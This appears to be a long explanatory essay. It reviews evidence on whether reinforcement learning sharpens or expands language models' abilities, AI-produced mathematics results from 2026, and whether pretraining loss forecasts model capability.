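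In a second check, Yang examined the reasoning itself, using 40 problems that the base model solved in one to four of its eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. On 12 of them, the two models' solutions differed only in answer form or grading. On the other 28, language models reading the solutions identified 26 steps that decided the outcome, and all 26 also appeared in other attempts by the base model. The base model had written 17 of these steps in failed attempts without carrying them through. This directly supports the reweighting version of the hypothesis, although it relies on language models to judge what counts as the same step.

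The definition of reach excludes problems that the base model never solved but on which it ran out of tokens at least once, and this could hide real expansion. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain in recipes with long budgets and a third in the rest. In the long-budget recipes, even with 64,000 tokens, the base model solved only 8% of the problems in this group that the trained model solved. Counting all these problems as unsolved would still leave reach below 2 points for every long-budget recipe that Yang reran. The exception among the short-budget recipes is ProRL v2, whose reach would be 6.7 points. In 56 of 57 such cases that Yang checked, the base model's attempts contained the deciding step.

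All twenty recipes started from thinking models whose abilities distillation had already widened. The near-zero reach therefore means that reinforcement learning added little to models already good at this kind of work.

Yang also tested whether practice on some problems helps with others, which the expansion reading requires. Repeated training of an 8-billion-parameter model on 60 hard physics problems raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but its success rate on 293 other hard problems did not change. In separate runs, Yang supplied the physical setup that the model was missing, through hints, worked derivations and other means, but could not show that any of them helped on new problems more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. These runs were short, at most 60 updates, so they show that transfer isn't automatic but not what a long run would do.

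### Agents that use tools over several turns

Mathematics may be a poor place to look for new abilities, because pretraining data contains so much of it. Agents, models that work on a task over several turns by calling tools and reading the results, have to do things that are rarer in ordinary text. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* extends pass@k to pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first look up the film and then search for the director's name. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts help very little.

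The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions and tested it with 64 attempts per question, each allowing up to five searches. On 100 two-step questions like the one about the director, the base model solved 77 and the trained model 81. On 100 questions that needed two unrelated lookups, the count rose from 82 to 86. In each set, the trained model solved five questions that the base model had missed and missed one that the base model had solved. On the two-step questions, the trained model was slightly worse with one attempt (33.5% against the base model's 36.3%) but pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew, so the curves crossed in the opposite direction.

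These numbers are small. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of question gives ten gained and two lost, and a split this uneven or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A model that fails 64 times in a row could also still have a success rate of up to 4.6% (at 95% confidence), so the base model may already have been able to solve the newly solved questions occasionally.

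The experiment does show that the training method matters. A model trained on the same 200 questions by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate expert solutions, solved only 73 of the two-step questions. It also became more repetitive, producing about 15 distinct search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the base model and 45 for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

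Two-step search is a plausible example of a skill built from parts, since the base model can already write a query and read a page. But scores levelled off at two rounds of search for both models, so training did not increase the number of useful rounds. The paper attributes most of the gain to better use of the retrieved text. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that it is still disputed whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. If reinforcement learning can do this, that would be the clearest way past the bound, because a few basic skills can combine in a very large number of ways.

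On a wider range of agent tasks, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, found mostly losses from further training. They compared 14 pretrained models from four families with their developers' post-trained releases, allowing up to 128 attempts per task on three benchmarks. They gave the base models a simple prompt and a lenient parser for their tool calls, so that clumsy formatting didn't count against them. The base models usually did far worse than the post-trained versions with one attempt, but often did better with 128.

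The biggest gap was on WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a suitable product on a simulated shopping site. Within 128 attempts, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model solved more than 85% of the tasks and the released version solved 56%. The base model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 88% of the tasks. On most of these, the released version either always succeeded or always failed. Across all tasks, it always succeeded on 26% and always failed on 44%. Larger base models overtook their released versions in fewer attempts. On WebShop, the smallest Gemma base model still hadn't done so after 128 attempts, but the largest needed only about three.

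Two things weaken this as evidence about reinforcement learning. The released models had gone through all of their developers' further training, which usually includes supervised fine-tuning, and developers keep most of the details secret. Oh and colleagues also switched off the models' thinking mode, which removes much of what reinforcement learning may have taught them.

The "tax" in the title measures how much less a model gains from extra attempts after this training. It was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. However, the tax is also positive for a model that recovers from a failure after two more tries instead of fifty, so a positive value doesn't always mean that the model can no longer solve problems it could solve before.

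Oh and colleagues isolated the effect of reinforcement learning in their own runs, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two puzzles, Sokoban (pushing boxes into place) and FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling through the ice). The table shows the runs that used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The adaptive version made attempts more random on problems the model kept failing and less random on problems it had mastered.

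| | Sokoban, pass@1 | Sokoban, pass@128 | FrozenLake, pass@1 | FrozenLake, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| Ordinary training | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| Adaptive randomness | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |

Adaptive randomness recovered about two thirds of the lost coverage on Sokoban and two fifths on FrozenLake. Results with a second algorithm were similar. Much of the narrowing in these runs therefore came from how the training explored, which developers can change. But pass@128 stayed below the starting model's in every run, so better exploration reduced the loss of coverage without extending it beyond the starting model's.

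### Training runs that start earlier, last longer or add help

Released models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say why reinforcement learning expands one model's reach and not another's. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) had more control because they pretrained their own 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics. They saved copies during pretraining, then trained each copy with reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, or supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

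After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@32 substantially. These figures exclude some runs from the earliest checkpoints that never improved. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32 by a large amount, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered pass@32 slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening comes from the usual order of training and isn't inherent in reinforcement learning.

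The results don't fully support that conclusion. For most copies of the model, the two routes ended at about the same pass@32. The first route looks like expansion because it starts from a weaker model, and the second looks like sharpening because supervised fine-tuning has already produced most of the improvement. Earlier fine-tuning also can't explain the crossing curves in general, since the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Those models were larger and had far more pretraining. Their curves often crossed only after more than 32 attempts, but Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. A model that has barely learned arithmetic can still improve a lot within that limit.

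Their other results support the idea that pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning straight after pretraining compared less well with supervised fine-tuning. A model four times as large started from a higher score but gained no more from the training, while adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining greatly increased the gain. The base model's pass@k also predicted how well the trained model would do. Supervised fine-tuning on about 23 different solutions to each problem, instead of one, beat reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32. As with distillation, the network could learn more from solutions it was given than from its own attempts.

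If a model can't learn from successes it never samples, researchers can supply a few. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a training procedure around this idea in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those at the edge of its ability. They then picked ten that it rarely solved and ten just beyond its reach, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to those twenty. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems chosen to suit its current level. They repeated this cycle three times.

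Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 averaged 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is large for about sixty worked solutions, but not all of it can be credited to reinforcement learning, because the teacher supplied reasoning that the model had failed to find. Two of the three benchmarks were AIME contests, so lucky answers may also have contributed. Still, the result suggests that the bound can be easy to move with outside information.

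Yang's comparison includes two recipes built on a similar idea. QuestA puts part of a solution into every training prompt, and KnowRL adds hints to about four prompts in five. On a harder set of 671 physics problems, these two had the highest reach of the twenty recipes, but the higher of the two was only 1.8 points. KnowRL also trains on QuestA's problems, so Yang notes that the problems, rather than the hints, may explain the result.

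Defenders of expansion also argue that the results are negative because most training runs stop too early. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the main test of this explanation. Its developers reported that long training enlarged the set of problems their model could solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers saw new patterns of reasoning emerge but also acknowledged some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k.

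The independent evidence on its successor, ProRL v2, is mixed. This model trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science. Yang found that, at the budget used in training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing within that budget. Yet it accounts for two of the five physics problems that survived the recheck. It also solved, at least half the time, three problems that its base model had failed in all eight attempts, and there were no cases of the reverse. Across the sixteen recipes with a stated training length, length had almost no correlation with this kind of reach (0.13). Long training may help slightly, but there are too few cases to tell whether the length or the data was responsible.

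Mittal and colleagues found that a task reward beats narrow sharpening on hard mathematics. This suggests that any limit on training is set by what the base model occasionally gets right, which is well above what its most likely answers achieve. In the run that Yue and colleagues followed, the base model could solve 69% of the new problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model never solved more than 29% with one attempt. Even if training can never pass 69%, the trained model still had more than 40 percentage points to gain.

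### When the bound held and when it moved

| Study | Starting models | Most attempts per problem | Problems the model could solve after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Pretrained or fine-tuned, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 1,024 | About as many or fewer |
| Wen and colleagues | Pretrained, 32 billion | 1,024 | More on AIME if the reasoning must be sound, no clear change elsewhere |
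| Yang | Thinking models, 1.5 to 32 billion | 8, or 64 in most rechecks | Almost the same |
| *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* | Fine-tuned, 7 billion | 64 | Slightly more on search questions |
| Oh and colleagues, training runs | Fine-tuned, 7 billion | 128 | Fewer |
| Bansal and colleagues | Partly pretrained, 1 billion | 32 | More, or slightly fewer after supervised fine-tuning |
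| Cai and colleagues | Five models, 7 to 8 billion | 256 | More, with a teacher's help |

The bound mostly held when the starting model was already competent at the kind of task and learned only from its own attempts. It moved most clearly when the starting model had learned little of the task so far, or when somebody supplied solutions that it couldn't find. Both exceptions are consistent with the idea that a model has to stumble on a success before it can learn from it, because a weak model practising on easy problems finds plenty of successes, and a model that is given solutions doesn't need to find them.

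The strongest evidence against the practical version comes from competent models that learned, without outside help, to solve problems their base models could not. It includes the AIME results with checked reasoning, the few extra search questions, Yang's five physics problems, and the reports from the developers of ProRL and AceReason-Nemotron. The effects that independent researchers have measured are small or depend on a language model's judgement, but there are enough of them that a strict bound looks unlikely.

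Studies that allow few attempts tend to find expansion, so the gains at 32 attempts in Bansal and colleagues' experiment are weaker evidence for expansion than they look, and Yang's finding of almost none at eight attempts is stronger evidence against it. Even 1,024 failed attempts rule out only success rates above about one in 340. None of these studies can distinguish a problem that the base model would solve once in 10,000 attempts from one that it would never solve. The difference matters because a developer with enough computing power could train on the first kind.

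All of the models are also small by current standards, with at most about 35 billion parameters. The controlled training runs were short, lasting about 1,000 steps in the search experiment and at most sixty updates in Yang's. Leading developers train much larger models for much longer, on many more kinds of task. Oh and colleagues quote the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that a base model determines most of a finished model's potential, but add that Lambert thinks this may fit lighter training better than the heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models. They leave open whether training on that scale takes a model further. The experiments are good evidence about the effects of modest reinforcement learning on small models, but weak evidence about the limits of much heavier training.

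## What AI's new results show about growth beyond human data

The best-known program to improve beyond its human training data played Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, then improved it with reinforcement learning on games against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games. It started from the rules and a network with random settings, and after three days of playing itself it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

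Sharpening therefore can't be a general law of reinforcement learning, because a random network has practically no chance of playing a whole game well. But Go made learning easier, since a computer can play millions of games quickly and score each one without error. One player wins even when both are very weak, so there is always something to reinforce, whereas a language model that fails all eight attempts at a problem learns nothing from it. The opponent improved along with the network, which kept the games at a useful difficulty. AlphaGo Zero also searched many possible continuations before each move, and the network learned from the result, which was usually better than its own first choice.

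Mathematics has only some of these advantages. A computer can check a formal proof as reliably as it can score a game, but an open problem provides no opponent of matching strength, and all attempts to solve it may fail. The mathematical results of 2026 are more direct evidence than the Go results because they came from language models.

### Three results that nobody had written down

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, which is only slightly more than n because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, and most experts agreed. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ)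 pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The square grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with richer number systems, using larger ones as the number of points grew. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In it, Sawin explains why people had missed the idea. With any single richer system, kept fixed, the natural construction gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly tried to build a counterexample this way and had thought of letting the systems grow, but that looked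 too hard to control.

*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This version is 14,831 lines long and assumes two earlier published theorems.

OpenAI disclosed more about this result than developers usually do. It said the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem, and that it had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people later improved the write-up using an AI coding tool. OpenAI also published an abridged record of the model's reasoning and measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) estimates from the length of that record that the successful attempt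 took at most one to two million tokens and cost less than about $100.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It held that any such map that is reversible near every point is also reversible overall. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample with three variables, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts. The map is reversible near every point, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point.

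Anyone who knows some algebra can check the counterexample in minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified it in Isabelle, another proof checker. Finding it was much harder. A formula in the mathematician Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new blog, 2026) shows that 1,329 coefficients have to cancel, while a general polynomial of that size has only 120 to adjust, so brute force was very unlikely to find the map. The two-variable case remains open.

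According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. We can't tell from this how many attempts came before it or how much people steered the search, but the answer wasn't in the training text. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample.

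The third result concerns how fast two matrices, square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns, can be multiplied. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and later work had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, the lowest possible, since any method has to produce n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) traces the results that OpenAI's models produced on this question over about two months. A result in late September lowered the exponent to below 2.258, and another on October 2 lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

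Several researchers have since re-proved the upper bound in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for specialists. OpenAI formalised the exact value of the exponent in Lean. The November proof depends on other new manuscripts in OpenAI's collection, so these models' results already build on one another.

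### The yield of the October release

A few striking successes reveal little about how often a model succeeds. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, points out that the result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is more informative because the company also said roughly how many problems it had given the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that an unreleased model was given about 4,000 problems and produced the 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups of related results. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems.

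*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6% of everything it tried, and another 27% as solved in special cases. The paper also reports that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. A month earlier, OpenAI had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The proof took 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds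 More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

The Navier–Stokes proof is also weaker evidence of growth beyond human work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research. If the system drew on that research, some of the new ideas came from people who hadn't yet published them.

A single prompt can involve more than one attempt in the sense of pass@k. OpenAI measured the average effort as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, and Rybin thinks such systems run between 5 and 100 copies of a model in parallel and combine their best ideas. Even a single copy can try and abandon many approaches before it answers. The published reasoning for the unit distance proof shows the model working quickly through a wide range of ideas, then slowing down to develop the one that worked.

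The 9% figure could also mean two very different things. The model may reliably make progress on a small share of the problems, or it may have a small chance of making progress on each of them. Rybin raised this question in May 2026 about an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Pro, which by Rybin's estimate solved 0.4% of minor open problems in one shot. Suppose OpenAI ran its October model on the same 4,000 problems again. If the first explanation is right, the model would make progress on the same 372. If it instead has a 9.3% chance on every problem, it would make progress on only about 35 of those 372 again, and fifty runs would produce progress on over 99% of the whole list. Rybin thinks the first explanation is mostly right but says the question needs more experiments.

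### A ceiling at human knowledge, and a ceiling at human methods

These results show that language models can go beyond existing human knowledge. The unit distance construction, the Jacobian counterexample and the value 9/4 weren't in any text that a model could have copied. Two of the three also contradict what most experts believed.

Models might still be limited in another way, to methods that people have already developed, even if they combine them in new ways. The unit distance proof fits this description fairly well. Alon and colleagues trace its main ideas to earlier papers in number theory. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen gives a similar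 account of another OpenAI proof, which extends his own work. The proof starts where Yuen's paper stopped and overcomes the limits of its method with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew between them.

But Arul Shankar, another of the nine, concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. Human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known parts, so being limited to known parts may not restrict a model much. It could still combine methods from every field, and no person knows every field well enough to do that.

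Timothy Gowers, who also contributed to the companion paper, suggests measuring how far a proof lies from what is already known by the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample, and another, which Sawin proposed, would be to use number systems of growing size while keeping the primes involved small. An expert without the hints could try every possible sequence of k bits, which takes about 2^k tries, or about a thousand for 10 bits, a million for 20 and a trillion for 40.

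The same arithmetic connects Gowers' idea to coverage. A base model that could complete the proof with a k-bit hint, but otherwise picks its direction at random, would succeed about once in 2^k attempts. With a 10-bit hint, that is about once in a thousand attempts, and reinforcement learning would only have to sharpen what the base model can already do. With a 40-bit hint, the base model would practically never succeed, so a trained model that regularly did would count as expansion. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short hint, but calls this wild speculation.

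Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, since persistence and luck can sometimes produce one without deep insight. That explanation fits the October results less well, because Leech and colleagues count only 21% of them as counterexamples. But a short hint can also be enough to find a general proof, so the low share of counterexamples doesn't show that the model had to depart further from known methods.

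### What would decide between sharpening and expansion

Both readings can explain all of this. On the sharpening reading, the base model would occasionally have taken each step of the unit distance proof, and reinforcement learning made it persistent and accurate enough to take them all in one attempt. On the expansion reading, conducting long investigations is an ability the base model lacked and the training built. Nobody outside the companies has measured what the base models behind these results could do with many attempts. Improvements in the finished models don't settle the question either, because a new model usually has better pretraining as well as more reinforcement learning.

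The most useful disclosure would be the base model's success rate on the same problems. OpenAI has already measured how its finished models' success on the unit distance problem varies with computing, so it could run a similar test on the base model. The comparison would have to give both models equal computing, since one successful attempt of two million tokens uses as many tokens as 500 attempts of 4,000. It would also need a prompt that elicits serious mathematics from a model not trained to follow instructions.

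Counting successes might not be enough, because even a very long run of failures doesn't rule out a small chance of success. A developer could learn more by giving the base model the proof up to each decisive step and recording how often it takes that step or an equivalent one. If every step appeared occasionally, the base model could already do each part of the proof, however rarely it did them all in one attempt. If one step never appeared in a very large number of attempts, that would suggest expansion. The developer could then test copies of the model saved during reinforcement learning to find when the step first appeared and which training problems came before it.

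Developers would also have to disclose what went into the base model. If its pretraining text included solutions written by earlier models trained with reinforcement learning, a finding of sharpening would apply only to the latest run, because the earlier runs might have created the abilities that it sharpened. OpenAI has published little information of this kind so far. Only ten of the October proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

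AI could grow beyond human data even if reinforcement learning only sharpens what a base model can already do. Once people or proof checkers have confirmed a model's new theorem, developers can add it to the pretraining data for the next base model, which then starts with knowledge that no person discovered. Repeating this cycle could keep improving the base models that reinforcement learning sharpens, at least in fields where somebody can tell correct results from mistakes.

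### Why the successes are in mathematics

Mathematics is one of the few fields where checking a new idea is easy. OpenAI describes it as a good test of reasoning because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker suits such problems, which may be why models do so well on them and less well on open-ended work. But there is also a selection effect. If a model had an equally original idea about how to run a school system, nobody could confirm it within a week, so it would not appear on a list of AI discoveries.

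Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through entire lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a person picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. Working through a list finds the problems that happen to suit the model, so these successes don't show that the model could solve a particular problem that somebody needs solved.

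Progress has been slower in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how many independent solutions it has in whole numbers or fractions. The mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. Nobody has settled whether ranks can grow without limit.

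These records are easy to check, because a computer can confirm that 29 solutions are independent. But a reliable checker doesn't guarantee quick progress. One possible reason is that curves of very high rank are extremely rare, and a failed search may reveal little about where to look next. Faster searching with a known technique can still break records, but the larger question about ranks probably needs a new idea. Litt, who works in the field these curves belong to, thinks well-known open problems usually need new theory rather than a clever argument. In May 2026, Litt wrote that AI had so far had minimal impact on the field, but expected that to change before long.

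## Whether pretraining progress forecasts capability

If reinforcement learning only sharpens what a base model can already do, measurements of the base model should show roughly how good the finished model can get. That would help forecasters, because developers can measure a base model before reinforcement learning starts. The usual measurement, pretraining loss, also tends to improve predictably as developers add computing power.

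Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, likewise holds that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

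Leading companies rarely share their loss figures, so outsiders had little chance to test the idea on frontier models. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki released the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

### What the loss figures measure

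To compute the loss, a developer takes text that the model hasn't seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.03.

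OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 on that sample and GPT-4.5 a loss of about 0.876, which correspond to typical probabilities of 40.5% and 41.6% for the correct token. This small difference compounds, so over 1,000 tokens GPT-4.5 gives the real text a probability more than a trillion times as high as GPT-4o does.

Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage of code is 200, its loss per token is 0.91 when it splits the passage into 220 tokens and 0.80 when it splits it into 250. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token makes Anthropic's models look better. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would correct for this. But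 oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, explains that each company also tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable.

### Equal loss, unequal models

Testing the forecast also requires a measure of what finished models can do. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's version, the method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. In its standard form, it assumes that

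expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests together.

The summary by oaoage gives both numbers for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3.

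| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points, and GPT-4.5 scored well below both o1 and o3. A forecast based on loss alone would have put the first three about level and GPT-4.5 above them all. Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so if Anthropic's version works the same way, 22 points is more than the gap between those two models.

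Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. The 3-point difference between 3.5 and 3.6 could be noise, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro is about 7 points wide. The 12-point difference between GPT-4.5 and o3 is much harder to dismiss as noise.

Loss still seems to matter when the later training is similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long chain of reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. If the same ratio of score gain to loss reduction held generally, loss would have to fall by about 0.06 to match o3's gain over GPT-4o through pretraining alone. Two models are too few to estimate that ratio reliably, but the figure gives some idea of how much pretraining progress the later training replaced.

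Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. The table can't show how much, because o3 also writes long chains of reasoning and so uses far more computation on each answer. Developers also often add mid-training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of synthetic reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, took part in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion that Patel (2026) published in September. According to 张's Chinese report on that discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge said that mid-training already brings a model about 80% of the way to its final state. If that holds for o3, a good part of its lead came from mid-training, which neither pretraining loss nor reinforcement learning accounts for.

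The longer record is consistent with the table. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that, except for GPT-4.5, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. Capability improved faster during much of the same period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and developers' growing focus on reinforcement learning. Benchmarks favour the kinds of task that developers train for, so the index may overstate the speed-up, but it would have to be badly wrong for loss to have tracked capability in those years.

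### Why sharpening survives the comparison

The sharpening hypothesis is compatible with the table, in which three models with the same loss have very different capability scores. The hypothesis concerns what a base model can do in many attempts, while a capability index mostly reflects what a finished model does in one. Suppose a base model can solve 70% of a set of problems if it gets enough attempts. Light training might produce a model that solves 30% of them in one attempt, and heavy training a model that solves 60%. These two models would have very different scores, even though they share a base model and neither solves any problem that the base model couldn't.

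The comparison rules out forecasting a finished model's capability from pretraining loss alone. Even if the base model sets a ceiling, finished models can fall short of it by very different amounts, and the loss doesn't indicate by how much.

The hypothesis predicts that gains from a single base model will eventually shrink. The index rose 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 and 6.5 points from o1 to o3. The smaller second gain could be the start of a plateau, but two steps are too few to fit a curve, and a point near 145 may not represent the same amount of improvement as a point near 130. OpenAI kept improving its models up to GPT-5.2 without much better pretraining loss, so any ceiling at that loss was above o3's level.

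Loss is a poor guide to the ceiling as well, because it averages over every token, while success at a hard problem can depend on one of them. Suppose a base model finds a 1,000-token solution easy except for one decisive token, which it produces once in a thousand attempts. If better pretraining raises that to once in ten, the loss on this solution falls by ln(100)/1,000, or about 0.005, which is a sixth of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. But the model now solves the problem in a tenth of its attempts, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to reinforce. On ordinary code, where the decisive step almost never comes up, the loss might not change at all.

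Loss can also fall without a useful gain in capability. A model that gets better at predicting how a company's programmers name their variables will have a lower loss on that company's code, but it may be no better at anything people care about.

### Forecasting from coverage instead

Coverage should be a better predictor. In small-model experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the base model's pass@k predicted the results of reinforcement learning, but this may not hold for frontier models on long tasks.

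In theory, a forecaster could calculate the trained model's score instead of relying on a correlation. Ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem, so the forecaster would need only that factor and the base model's success rate on each problem. If the factor is 1,000, training raises a success rate of one in a thousand to about one half, but a rate of one in a million to only about one in a thousand.

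Such a forecast can be too high, because real training usually falls short of the ideal, or too low, because practice on some problems can raise success rates on others, which the calculation ignores. The most interesting problems are those the base model almost never solves, and measuring its success rate on them takes the most computing. Finding an ability that appears once in a million attempts takes around a million attempts, which is expensive, and a checker to grade them, so it is impossible for tasks without one.

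### The fall in loss since early 2026

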